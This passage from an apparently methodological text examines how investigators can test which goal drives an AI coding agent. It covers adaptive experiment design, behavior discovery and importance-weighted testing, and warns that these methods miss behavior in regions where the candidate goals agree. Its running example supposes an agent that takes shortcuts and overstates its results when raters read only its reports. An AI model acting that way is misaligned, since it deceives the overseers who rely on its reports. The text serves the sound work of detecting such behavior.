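Agreement among candidates supports their shared prediction only if they would probably have disagreed had the prediction been wrong. Suppose two teams each predict type 3 correctly 70% of the time, and when both are wrong, they make the same mistake one time in ten. If their errors are independent, agreement raises the chance that they are right from 70% to 98%. If both teams rely on the same assumption, they agree whether or not it is true, and the chance stays at 70%.

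Philosophers of science debate how much to worry about theories that nobody has thought of, and an investigator faces a version of the same question about an agent's goals. Stanford argues that scientists often accept a theory by eliminating its rivals, which is reliable only if they have considered all the plausible ones. He thinks history shows that they usually have not. Darwin, for instance, thought that parents' features directly caused their offspring's features and failed to consider that the genetic material might cause both. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of and that fit the evidence equally well. Later evidence could distinguish these rivals from today's theories, just as type 3 tests would distinguish C from A.

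Philip Kitcher replies that a rival should reduce confidence in a theory only once somebody produces that rival. Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith object that Stanford's cases show the limits of individual scientists, while a large community working for a long time may find what each of its members misses. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, adds that the sample is biased. Stanford studied theories that scientists later replaced, so each must have had a rival that its supporters overlooked, and this is little evidence about theories that have survived.

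These replies give less reason to trust a list of candidate goals. A few people may write such a list in weeks, without the long collective search that Forber and Godfrey-Smith rely on. Kitcher's reply concerns whether to give up a belief, but the investigator only has to decide whether to run some tests in situations where the candidates predict the same behavior. The mere possibility of a missing goal can justify those tests without justifying general doubt.

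A failed search for other goals is some evidence that few exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that failing to find an alternative to a theory raises the probability that its predictions are correct, given some weak assumptions, including that a theory is more likely to be right when it has fewer possible rivals. But they also show that the failure can be evidence, possibly stronger evidence, that the problem is too hard for the people searching. In a blog post, they add that the increase in the theory's probability may be negligible. For goals, the strength of the argument depends on whether the search could have succeeded. Rereading transcripts of type 1 tests would never have suggested C, because A and C predict the same behavior in those tests.

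### Finding tests inside the region

The candidates give no reason to test situations where they all predict the same behavior, so those tests have to be chosen another way. The simplest is to draw situations at random from deployment. Fourteen draws have a 96% chance of including at least one type 3 situation, and common situations, where errors matter most, are drawn most often. Random draws are less effective at finding rare situations. A situation that makes up 1% of deployment takes about 300 draws to appear with 95% probability.

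A space-filling design spreads tests evenly over the features that describe a situation, such as who reads the output and how much is at stake. It reaches rare combinations of features, but ten yes-or-no features already have 1,024 combinations, and the design cannot vary a feature that nobody listed. Tests also need deliberate variety, because situations chosen at random can be too similar. Amin and Singh noticed that placing each wall of a maze with probability one half nearly always gives a maze with about half of the possible walls, so they also generated mazes in which the density of walls varied by row and column.

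A more adaptive method uses a flexible model that predicts behavior directly from the situation, without assuming any goal. The investigator chooses the tests expected to give the most information about behavior. In the simplest version, the shortcut rate in each type of situation is a separate unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. One test of an untried type then yields an expected 0.193 nats about its rate. After ten type 1 tests with nine shortcuts, another type 1 test would yield only 0.038, so the investigator would turn to types 2 and 3, even though A and B predict the same behavior in type 3. With many types of situation, a model has to generalize from one to another to be useful, and its predictions for an untested type may then be confident but wrong.

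Open-ended behavior discovery goes further by letting an AI model propose what to look for. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, studied how to keep such a search from reporting patterns that aren't real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported patterns that are false. Their method, DISCO, works as follows:

1. A discovery model proposes a pattern in the target's behavior or returns to an earlier proposal. The program sends the target a batch of prompts and tests the results against the null hypothesis that the pattern is absent.
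2. The program converts the test's p-value $p$ into an e-value, $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, with $\kappa$ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value averages at most 1, so large values are evidence against it. The program multiplies the e-values from successive batches.
3. In the main experiments, testing of a pattern stopped after three batches, or earlier if the product reached 50 or fell below 0.99.
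4. When the budget runs out, the program ranks the patterns by their products. It reports the top $k$, for the largest $k$ at which the $k$th product is at least $K/(\alpha k)$, where $K$ is the number of patterns tested and $\alpha$ is the permitted false discovery rate.

With 20 patterns and $\alpha = 0.1$, a single discovery needs a product of 200, while four discoveries need 50 each. An earlier procedure, eBH, uses the same rule but requires an upper limit on $K$ in advance, and setting that limit too high raises the threshold. DISCO instead uses the number of patterns actually tested. To keep the guarantee, its standard version gives the discovery model only a coarse grade of each product when the model chooses what to test next, and the program makes a small correction to $\alpha$.

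The five tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and finding prompts for which an image generator draws too many right-handed people. The researchers gave every method the same number of queries and retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries.

| Method | False discovery rate, text | Confirmed patterns per run, text | False discovery rate, images | Confirmed patterns per run, images |
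|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target about itself | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| Fixed list of topics | 0.70 | 1.3 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Adaptive agent with a research log | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.53 | 3.5 |
| The same agent with eBH | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 6.9 |

DISCO confirmed the most patterns in the table and reported almost no false ones. However, a simpler rule that tests each pattern separately, with no guarantee about the false discovery rate, confirmed 7.9 patterns on text and 5.9 on images, also with almost no false ones. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from testing individual patterns repeatedly, which both methods do.

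In the agreement region, the null hypothesis for the coding agent is that it overstates its results at most 5% of the time when a rater reads only the report. Rejecting this would show that A and B are both wrong, even if the discovery model had not proposed goal C, but the model would still have to propose examining reports. On a task about when image generators draw accurate mirror images, DISCO confirmed only about one pattern per run, compared with 2.3 for the adaptive agent. Madras and colleagues suggest that the discovery models' built-in expectations about behavior were less useful in such an unusual domain. A search with a low false discovery rate can still miss any number of real patterns.

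## Adaptive experiments in cognitive science when all models are wrong

Cognitive psychologists test people much as an investigator might test a trained agent. They write down several mathematical models of how a person remembers or chooses, then use expected information gain (EIG) to pick the next stimulus. They call this adaptive design optimization (ADO). *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, a study of how people value delayed rewards, describes a version in which a program recomputes the best stimulus after every response, so that there should be no wasted trials. Here, a wasted trial is one that would be uninformative if the model were right, but psychologists know that their models are simplifications. Some have therefore studied what adaptive testing does when every model is wrong.

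### Separating three theories of forgetting

Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, applied the method to an old dispute about memory. Three formulas compete to describe the probability $p$ that a person still remembers a word after $t$ seconds:

- **Power:** $p = a(t+1)^{-b}$
- **Exponential:** $p = a e^{-bt}$
- **Hyperbolic:** $p = a/(1+bt)$

All three curves drop quickly and then level off, and years of ordinary experiments had not settled which is best. Unlike the goals in the coding example, each model has unknown parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its prediction for a test $x$ is therefore an average over their possible values $\theta$:

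$$P(y\mid m,x) = \int P(y\mid m,\theta,x)\,P(\theta\mid m)\,d\theta.$$

The program uses these averages to calculate how much a test should reveal about which model is true. After each result, it updates the probability of each model and the likely values of that model's parameters.

In each trial, participants studied six words, read distractor words aloud during the delay, and then typed the words they remembered. The researchers ran the experiment four times, with five new people each time. The program chose three delays between 1 and 40 seconds for each person, based on earlier people's results in the same experiment. The first person's delays were 1, 7 and 12 seconds. In the second experiment, the next person's were 1, 11 and 36.

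| Experiment | Final belief in power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.525 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Two experiments favored the power model, more clearly than any earlier study Cavagnaro and colleagues knew of. The other two were inconclusive, and the power model came last in both. They suspected that people differ, and recommended testing the same person at every stage.

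Differences between people could also produce false certainty. Suppose that everyone forgets exponentially, but at different rates, and that the rates $b$ follow a gamma distribution with shape $k$ and rate 1. Average recall is then

$$\int_0^\infty a e^{-bt}\,\frac{b^{k-1}e^{-b}}{\Gamma(k)}\,db = a(1+t)^{-k},$$

which is exactly the power formula. With enough people, an experimenter who pooled their results would become certain of the power model, although it described nobody. The missing candidate here is a model in which people forget at different rates.

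Cavagnaro and colleagues warn that the chosen delays are optimal only for separating the listed models, so they might be poor at separating a power curve from a logarithmic one. They recommend ADO for confirming theories, not for exploring. Exploring requires other methods, such as the automated system in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026).

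### Active learning bias

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, measured how much harm adaptive testing does when the list is incomplete. They simulated learners who chose tests by EIG and learners who drew them at random from the target distribution, which corresponds to the deployment mix. They scored each learner by its average loss on that distribution, where the loss on a case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what happened. Active learning bias (ALB) is the proportion by which adaptive testing raises this loss above the lowest that any listed model can achieve:

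$$\text{ALB} = \frac{\text{expected loss after adaptive testing}}{\text{loss of the best-fitting model}} - 1.$$

In the coding example, the investigator settles on goal A, which has a loss of 1.006 nats per case on the deployment mix. Goal B has a loss of 0.912, so the bias is about 0.10.

The first simulations used regression. The true function was a quadratic curve plus noise, with $x$ between 0 and 100. Each learner fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic, and made 100 observations. Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated experiments for each case. When the learner fitted a quadratic or a cubic, the truth was among the candidates, and adaptive choice reduced the loss faster than random choice, though both reached the same final level. When the learner fitted a line, adaptive choice ended with a higher loss than random choice.

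The EIG formula for regression shows why:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \tfrac12 \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{v(x)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the assumed variance of the noise, and $v(x)$ is the learner's remaining uncertainty about the height of the curve at $x$. This uncertainty depends on where the learner has already tested, but not on what it observed there. The learner could therefore choose every test in advance, and even a surprising result would not change them.

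The best long-run plan for learning a straight line puts half of the tests at each end of the range. Testing the middle seems less useful, because the height of any line at its midpoint is the average of its heights at the ends. Suppose the truth is $y=x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. Tests at the two ends lead to the line $y=x$, which is correct at both ends and too high everywhere between them. The best line for the whole interval is $y=x-\tfrac16$, with a mean squared error of 1/180. The mean squared error of $y=x$ is 1/30, so the adaptive learner's systematic error is six times that of the best line. More tests at the ends would make the learner more certain of $y=x$ without reducing this error.

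Sloman and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the degree of misspecification, which they measured as the average KL divergence of the best-fitting model from the truth. They had expected a worse model to lead to worse tests, but in these regressions the tests were the same however wrong the model was. Instead, the same unrepresentative tests produced more bias when the model fitted badly. The researchers saw the same pattern when they restricted the range of tests in other ways.

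### Gambles and the wrong theory of choice

To check whether the findings extended beyond regression, Sloman and colleagues simulated people choosing whether to accept gambles. Each of 200 randomly generated gambles offered a gain $G$ with probability $p$ and a loss of size $L$ otherwise. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in a simple version where the value of a gamble and the probability of accepting it are

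$$V = pG^{\alpha} - (1-p)L^{\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\varepsilon V}}.$$

The learner had to estimate $\alpha$, which controls how much large amounts count relative to small ones. The parameter $\varepsilon$ has the same role as $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula, so a lower value means noisier choices.

The simulated people actually followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. It replaces the value with

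$$V = w(p)G^{\alpha} - \Lambda\, w(1-p)L^{\alpha},$$

where $w$ distorts probabilities and $\Lambda$ gives extra weight to losses. The researchers set the parameters so that no version of expected utility theory could imitate the result. They ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 choices each and scored the learner's predictions on all 200 gambles. Adaptive choice gave systematically worse predictions than random choice. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory instead, adaptive choice reached the best-fitting predictions sooner. As in regression, the bias tended to be larger when the model was more wrong, although the relationship was weaker.

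Such a learner can miss informative gambles, such as an even chance of winning or losing \$10. Under the learner's theory, this gamble has a value of zero for every $\alpha$, so all candidates predict that the person accepts it half the time. The gamble is therefore in the agreement region, and the learner has no reason to choose it. However, a person who gives losses twice the weight of gains would accept it only 17% of the time, if $\alpha=0.5$, $\varepsilon=1$ and the person does not distort probabilities.

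These findings come from simulations, and Sloman and colleagues called for theory to explain when the bias occurs. Tang and colleagues later decomposed the error mathematically.

### Why assuming more noise reduces the bias

Sloman and colleagues repeated the regressions with learners who assumed that the noise had a standard deviation of 1,000, when it was really 100. The bias disappeared, and adaptive and random choice ended with almost the same loss. Assuming noisier choices also reduced the bias in the gambling simulations. In other simulations, where the learner classified cases into two groups, it reduced the bias but did not remove it.

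Learners that assume more noise could be less biased because they choose different tests or because they draw different conclusions from them. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers gave the high-noise learners the tests that the low-noise learners had chosen. The bias fell by nearly as much as when the high-noise learners chose their own tests, so the choice of tests explained little of the reduction.

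The improvement comes mainly from wider predictions. If a model predicts the wrong average by an amount $\delta$ and assumes a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the error adds $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to its loss. Making $\sigma$ ten times larger therefore divides the added loss by a hundred. But it hardly corrects the predicted average, because with plenty of data or a weak prior, the learner fits nearly the same line whatever noise it assumes.

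The drawback is that the learner's predictions are far too spread out. Even with the right curve, assuming ten times the true noise loses 1.81 nats per observation. The largest misspecification in the simulations fell from 4.44 to 1.85 nats, so almost all of what remained came from the exaggerated noise. Whenever the best line's original divergence was below about 1.8 nats, the extra noise made it larger. Adaptive and random choice can therefore end with the same loss because both lead to poor predictions.

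Assuming more noise also means learning less from each test, as Sloman and colleagues acknowledge. In the coding example, dividing $\beta$ by ten changes A's prediction in type 1 from 0.9 to 0.555 and B's from 0.1 to 0.445. Nine shortcuts in ten tests then raise the odds of A against B to about 6 to 1, instead of 43 million to 1. A's average divergence on the deployment mix falls from 0.480 to 0.180 nats. Most of this improvement comes from type 3, where both candidates now predict a shortcut 43% of the time and the true rate is 60%. But type 1 tests still have the highest EIG, type 3 tests still have none, and belief still moves toward A, though a tenth as fast.

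### Theory-driven and random experiments

Other researchers have questioned whether theories should guide the choice of experiments at all. Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman simulated a community of scientists in *Against Theory-Motivated Experimentation*, a 2022 preprint published in a journal in February 2026. Jessica Hullman describes the design in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022). Each scientist's theory was a small neural network that compressed and then reconstructed the scientist's data. The scientists chose experiments to confirm a theory, to falsify one, to resolve a disagreement between theories, to find something new, or at random. Dubova and her colleagues compared how well each theory explained its scientist's own data with how well it explained a representative sample of the simulated world.

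Scientists who chose experiments at random developed the best theories. Those who tried to confirm, falsify or resolve disagreements thought highly of their own theories, which were often wrong. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova explains that these scientists had collected a narrower set of data, so they were less likely to see observations that challenged their theories. Dubova said in a comment on Hullman's post that all three researchers had expected falsification and disagreement to work best. The researchers ran many more simulations and found none in which choosing experiments by theory led to better theories.

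Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, tested whether the result depended on such an artificial world in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023). They generated data from four established models of human behavior and fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The program started with ten experimental conditions and added ten more in each of 50 rounds. The "model comparison" rule selected conditions where the predictions of regressions with and without interactions between factors differed most. The "falsification" rule selected conditions where a neural network predicted that the current regression's error would be largest. They ran 20 simulations of each combination of rule and behavioral model, and measured the final error over all possible conditions.

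| Simulated behavior | Mean squared error, random choice | Change with model comparison | Change with falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorizing objects | 0.074 | +39% | +25% |
| Choosing between gambles | 0.395 | +1% | −2% |
| Naming colors or reading words (Stroop task) | 0.231 | +4% | +4% |
| Switching between tasks | 0.047 | +37% | +23% |

Model comparison, the rule most like EIG, did worse than random choice in all four cases. In task switching, its error grew as it collected more data. Falsification, which is also theory-driven, did better than random choice for gambles. A rule that used no theory and chose conditions unlike the earlier ones performed about as well as random choice in all four cases.

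Musslick and colleagues attribute the poor results to narrow sampling, because the theory-driven rules collected less varied outcomes. This can't be the whole explanation. Another rule, which chose the conditions where the regression was least confident, collected the least varied outcomes in all four cases but still matched random choice in three of them.

Several assumptions favor random choice in these studies. Theories were scored across the whole space of experiments, and random experiments sample that same space, so the random learner trains on the mix that determines its score. This comparison is fair for an investigator who wants accurate predictions across a known deployment mix, but less relevant to one who wants to identify a mechanism or predict behavior in a particular rare situation. The model comparison rule also differs from EIG because it uses only the size of the disagreement,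 not how strongly the data already favor one model.

Hullman raises a more practical difficulty. Nobody can sample experiments at random without first deciding what the possible experiments are. As a compromise, Hullman suggests that researchers define the range of situations their theory should cover and sample that range more representatively.

A commenter on Hullman's post gives an example from economics. Researchers disagreed about whether Nash equilibrium, a standard theory of strategic choice, predicts how people play games. Supporters tended to test it on games where it predicted well, and opponents tested it on games where it predicted badly. Each side's experiments confirmed its view until Al Roth and colleagues proposed testing the theory on randomly selected games.

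### The illusion of understanding

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) used further simulations to examine how researchers overestimate their theories. It extended the earlier model to communities of 20 to 200 scientists who also copied parts of one another's theories. Each community conducted 2,500 experiments over 300 rounds. The 2,301 simulations differed in the complexity of the world and in how strongly the scientists preferred to copy theories that seemed successful.

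Louis and Dubova call the gap between a theory's perceived and actual success an illusion of understanding. The gap appeared even among scientists who never copied each other, and it grew with the number of variables in the world (rank correlation 0.82). A stronger preference for successful theories also widened the gap. This preference improved the worst quarter of theories (correlation 0.36) but made the best quarter worse (−0.57), and it hardly changed average performance. Scientists who copied the same apparent successes ended up with similar theories and explored fewer alternatives.

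The researchers also used an optimizer to adjust the community's habits so that its theories would look as successful as possible. The optimizer favored copying successful theories and giving scientists larger neural networks, which can memorize noise. The final settings ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only the 32nd for actual success.

Part of the gap follows from the design. The scientists judged each theory on the data used to train it, and almost any flexible model does better on its training data than on new data. The number of experiments stayed fixed as the number of variables grew, so the scientists in complex worlds covered less of the space. The paper also describes perceived success as absolute error and actual success as percentage error, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. The effects on the best and worst theories don't have this problem,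 because they compare actual success under different copying habits. But these are effects of copying, so they provide little evidence about whether EIG chooses good experiments.

### When one model is nearly right

None of this evidence counts against adaptive testing when the list contains a good model. A misleading prior is also less dangerous than a missing model. *Knowing what to know* reports that adaptive design for estimating parameters outperformed other sequential methods even when the prior was misleading. Enough data can correct such a prior, as long as it gives the right parameter value some probability.

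A nearly right model can be worth finding quickly. Suppose the coding agent took the shortcut 85% of the time in type 1, 55% in type 2 and 7% in type 3. A's predictions of 90%, 60% and 5% would all be slightly wrong, but A would lose only 0.005 nats per case on the deployment mix, compared with 0.480 when the agent's goal is C. At the average rate of learning, about three type 1 tests would raise belief in A from 50% to 99%. About 43 tests would be needed if they were drawn at random from deployment, because most deployment tests hardly distinguish A from B.

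In type 1, A fits an agent with goal C even better than it fits the agent it nearly describes, so an investigator cannot tell from the type 1 results whether A is nearly right everywhere.

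## Importance weighting and randomly interleaved tests

In the coding example, the investigator becomes certain of goal A because every test goes to type 1, which makes up only 5% of deployment. Importance weighting corrects for this imbalance. The investigator picks situations to test at random, records the probability of each choice, and gives more weight to results from tests that were less likely to be run. On average, the weighted results then match those of tests drawn at random from deployment. The investigator may then settle on B, which is the better of the two listed goals but is also wrong.

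### The algorithm

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, designed the method for training classifiers when cases are free but correct answers are expensive. For goal tests, the free cases are situations from deployment, and the expense is running the agent and checking what it did. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a situation $x_t$ at random from the deployment mix.
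2. Choose a probability $p_t$ of testing the agent in it, based on the situation and all earlier results.
3. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability $p_t$. On heads, run the test and record the behavior $y_t$ with weight $1/p_t$. On tails, move on.
4. Pick the candidate with the lowest total weighted loss so far.

The loss $\ell$ can be minus the logarithm of the probability that the candidate gave to the observed behavior. If $Q_t$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the estimated loss of candidate $g$ after $T$ draws is

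$$L_T(g) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell(g;x_t,y_t).$$

This estimate is unbiased because each draw adds $\ell$ to the sum on average. With probability $p_t$ it adds $\ell/p_t$, and otherwise it adds nothing, so the average is $p_t \times \ell/p_t = \ell$. The expected value of $L_T(g)$ is therefore the candidate's true average loss on the deployment mix. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) shows that this works for any rule for choosing $p_t$, including an adaptive one, as long as $p_t$ is above zero and the coin toss doesn't depend on what the agent is about to do.

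If $p_t$ is zero for some situation, its results never enter the sum, and no weight on the other results can replace them. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that, for a fixed pool of cases, the estimate falls short by exactly what the ignored cases contribute to the average loss. If $p_t is very small, say 0.01, a single result counts a hundred times, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that result happened to be included.

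### A guarantee about the best candidate on the list

The 2008 paper proves a bound that covers both problems. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1, the list has $K$ candidates, and every $p_t$ is at least $p_{\min}$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated loss of every candidate is within

$$\frac{\sqrt2}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln K+\ln(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

of its true loss. The bound is loose. For two candidates, 95% confidence and an accuracy of 0.05, it asks for about 3,500 draws if the investigator tests every situation, and 350,000 if $p_{\min}$ is 0.1.

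In 2010, Beygelzimer and colleagues proved a bound for the error rate of the candidate that the algorithm picks. Each of their candidates commits to one answer per case, and the error rate is the share of wrong answers. If $g^*$ is the candidate with the lowest error rate and $g_n$ is the algorithm's choice after $n-1$ draws, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{err}(g_n) \le \mathrm{err}(g^*) + \sqrt{\frac{2C_0\ln n}{n-1}} + \frac{2C_0\ln n}{n-1},$$

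where $C_0$ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The last two terms shrink toward zero as $n$ grows, but nothing in the bound limits $\mathrm{err}(g^*)$. If every goal on the list mispredicts the agent at least 40% of the time, the algorithm can pick one that is wrong 40% of the time, and the theorem still holds. The guarantee concerns the best candidate on the list, not the truth.

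The savings also shrink when even the best candidate on the list has a high error rate, because the bound on the expected number of tests contains a term proportional to the number of draws times that error rate. No active method can avoid such a term in the worst case. For simplicity, the 2010 analysis also assumes that at least two candidates disagree in every situation. This excludes the agreement region, where the coding example has its largest error.

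Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, later derived a new bound for the weighted algorithm, which still requires a positive $p_{\min}$ and grows in proportion to $1/p_{\min}$. Some other active learners need the list to be nearly right. For example, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes a computationally efficient one whose guarantee applies only if the misspecification is no larger than the learner's target accuracy. Weighting has no such condition, though its guarantee is less informative when every candidate on the list is bad.

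### Weighted results in the coding example

An investigator can also choose the share of tests for each type directly. Each result's weight is then its type's share of deployment divided by that type's share of tests. Suppose the investigator runs 60% of tests in type 1, 20% in type 2 and 20% in type 3. A type 1 result gets a weight of 1/12 (0.05/0.60), a type 2 result gets 3.75, and a type 3 result gets 1.

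These tests favor A over B by about 1.0 nats each on average without the weights, but with them they favor B by 0.095 nats, exactly as random tests from deployment would. The weighted sum is no longer an ordinary Bayesian log-odds, because it counts one type 2 result as almost four.

Weighting also adds noise. A standard measure of this noise is the second moment, the average squared change in the weighted log-odds per test. It is 0.36 for random tests and 0.48 for the 60/20/20 split, where most results get little weight and the weighted log-odds depend on a few heavily weighted type 2 results.

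*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) compares such designs by effective sample size, the number of random tests that would give the same accuracy. It also uses the rule that the most efficient probabilities are proportional to the square root of the expected squared error in each situation. Here the corresponding quantity is the size of the change in the log-odds, which is 2.20 in type 1, 0.41 in type 2 and 0 in type 3, whatever the agent does. Multiplying by the deployment shares gives 0.110, 0.304 and 0, so the most efficient split is 26.5% type 1, 73.5% type 2 and no type 3.

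| Share of tests in types 1, 2 and 3 | Unweighted evidence per test | Weighted evidence per test | Second moment | Random tests equivalent to 100 of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 75 / 20 (random) | 0.095 for B | 0.095 for B | 0.36 | 100 |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 1.01 for A | 0.095 for B | 0.48 | 75 |
| 26.5 / 73.5 / 0 | 0.29 for A | 0.095 for B | 0.17 | 219 |

The efficient split more than doubles the value of each test for comparing A with B. But it never tests type 3, where A and B have the same large error.

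### Why efficient weighting avoids the agreement region

The algorithm in the 2008 paper automatically produces the same split. Its "loss-weighting" rule sets $p_t$ to the largest difference between the losses of any two remaining candidates, over all possible outcomes. Dividing the losses in the coding example by $\ln 20$, the largest of them, scales them to the required range of 0 to 1. The rule then tests 73% of the type 1 situations it draws, 14% of type 2 and none of type 3. Type 2 is fifteen times as common as type 1, so the tests are again 26.5% type 1 and 73.5% type 2.

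Beygelzimer and colleagues give an example that shows both the benefit and the drawback of this behavior. Nearly all cases are at a single point, where every candidate predicts 0 but the correct answer is always 1. The rest, a small fraction $\beta$, are at another point, where the candidates differ. The rule never requests an answer at the common point, so it needs only a fraction $\beta$ of the usual number of answers to find the best candidate, but it can't detect that every candidate is wrong about nearly every case.

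Skipping these cases doesn't affect the comparison, because they add the same loss to every candidate. The loss-weighting rule therefore has its own guarantee, which doesn't require a positive $p_{\min}$. However, skipping them does make the estimates of each candidate's own loss too low. On the deployment mix, A loses 1.006 nats per case and B loses 0.912. Without type 3 tests, the weighted estimates approach 0.643 and 0.548. The difference between them is correct, but both are too low by 0.364, which would mislead an investigator who used them to judge whether B fits well.

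To measure B's own loss, an investigator should choose different tests, applying the square-root rule to the size of B's loss instead of the difference between A and B. If the investigator knew the agent's true behavior, the rule would assign 45% of the tests to type 3. They don't know it, but even if they calculated the shares as though B were correct, type 3 would get 19%. So an investigator who uses weighting only to rank the candidates will neglect the agreement region, but one who uses it to measure B's loss need not.

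### Mixing random tests into an adaptive sequence

The simplest way to keep every probability above zero is to interleave random tests. For each test, the investigator draws a situation at random from deployment with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise runs the test that the adaptive rule recommends. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this works with any rule, including ones like EIG that always pick the single highest-scoring test. Each type then has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ times its deployment share, so no weight can exceed $1/\varepsilon$.

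Suppose one test in five is random and EIG chooses the rest. Type 1 then gets 81% of the tests, type 2 gets 15% and type 3 gets 4%. Without weights, belief still settles on A, because the results favor it by about 1.4 nats per test. The investigator would have to make about 95% of the tests random for unweighted results to favor B. With weights, the results favor B by the usual 0.095 nats per test, but 100 tests are worth only 57 random ones.

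Random tests reduce efficiency much less when the investigator adds them to the efficient split. With a 20% random share, 100 tests are worth 208 random tests instead of 219, but the investigator also runs about four type 3 tests, with only a 2% chance of running none. Even these few could reveal the error that A and B share. These results don't affect the weighted comparison of A and B, so the investigator has to examine them separately.

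The random share should be larger when the investigator trusts the adaptive rule less. Li and colleagues estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from a post-election survey, using a predictive model to choose whom to ask. They deliberately trained the model on little data, so its estimates of its own uncertainty were poor. Asking the people about whom the model was least certain gave a smaller effective sample size than asking people at random, because a few answers got extreme weights. To avoid this, they estimate the variance for different mixtures of the two rules and use the mixture with the lowest. With enough data and a good estimate of the model's errors, this mixture is never worse than either rule alone.

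Other recent work suggests that the random share should often be large. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026), Sfyraki and Wang reran an earlier experiment on the same kind of survey data. Half of each query probability in that experiment came from the model's uncertainty, and half was constant. Making the probability entirely constant gave slightly narrower confidence intervals, and the pattern was similar in three other datasets. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), uncertainty-based sampling worked best with a median random share of 75%. The paper's own method, OPAL, directly minimizes the variance of the final estimate and showed no systematic need for random tests. But a rule that minimizes the variance of the comparison between A and B excludes type 3, so an investigator with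 an incomplete list needs random tests for a reason these studies don't measure.

### When removing the bias helps and when it hurts

Farquhar and colleagues adapted weighting to a fixed pool of $N$ cases, from which a learner picks $M$ without repeats. In their estimator, LURE, the $m$th result gets the weight

$$v_m = (1-c_m) + c_m\,\frac{u_m}{q_m}, \qquad c_m = \frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

Here $q_m$ is the probability that the learner would pick that case at that stage, and $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability that a uniformly random pick would select it. Every weight is 1 if the learner picks uniformly at random, because then $q_m = u_m$, or if it tests the whole pool. An earlier version, PURE, is also unbiased, but it gives early picks more weight than late ones and is usually noisier.

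The researchers then trained models on actively chosen data with and without the weights. When they fitted a straight line to curved data, weighting reduced the loss on the full population and brought the fitted line close to the ideal one after a few observations. But for a neural network of about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, weighting made the final model slightly worse, even though the weighted estimates of the loss were unbiased and no noisier.

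Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias that comes from overfitting. A flexible model fits its training data better than new data, so its training loss is too low. Active selection favors difficult cases, which makes the training loss too high. In the neural network, the two errors were of similar size and partly canceled, so removing one of them did harm. A straight line hardly overfits, so there was nothing to cancel. (They call the effect of active selection on the estimated loss "active learning bias", while Sloman and colleagues used the term for the increase in a learner's final loss.)

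A short list of fully specified goals is more like the straight line, because the investigator only chooses which goal fits best, so weighting should usually help. The opposite may be true for an investigator who trains a flexible model to predict the agent's behavior directly.

### Weighted evaluation of language models

Farquhar and colleagues most strongly recommended weighting for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting is no longer a concern. Researchers now call this active testing. They usually use it to estimate how often a language model answers questions correctly, with a second model, the surrogate, predicting which questions will be most informative. An investigator could use the same methods to estimate how well a candidate goal predicts an agent's behavior, with the candidate in place of the language model and the behavior in place of the correct answers.

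Active testing works well on classification tasks. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) estimated the losses of models with up to 70 billion parameters on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. They used LURE and surrogates sometimes ten times smaller than the model under test. The median estimation error was 32% lower than with random testing. Active testing did badly in one case, which the researchers traced to many incorrect labels in the dataset. They also developed a way to estimate the error from a single run, but its 95% intervals contained the true error only 88% of the time.

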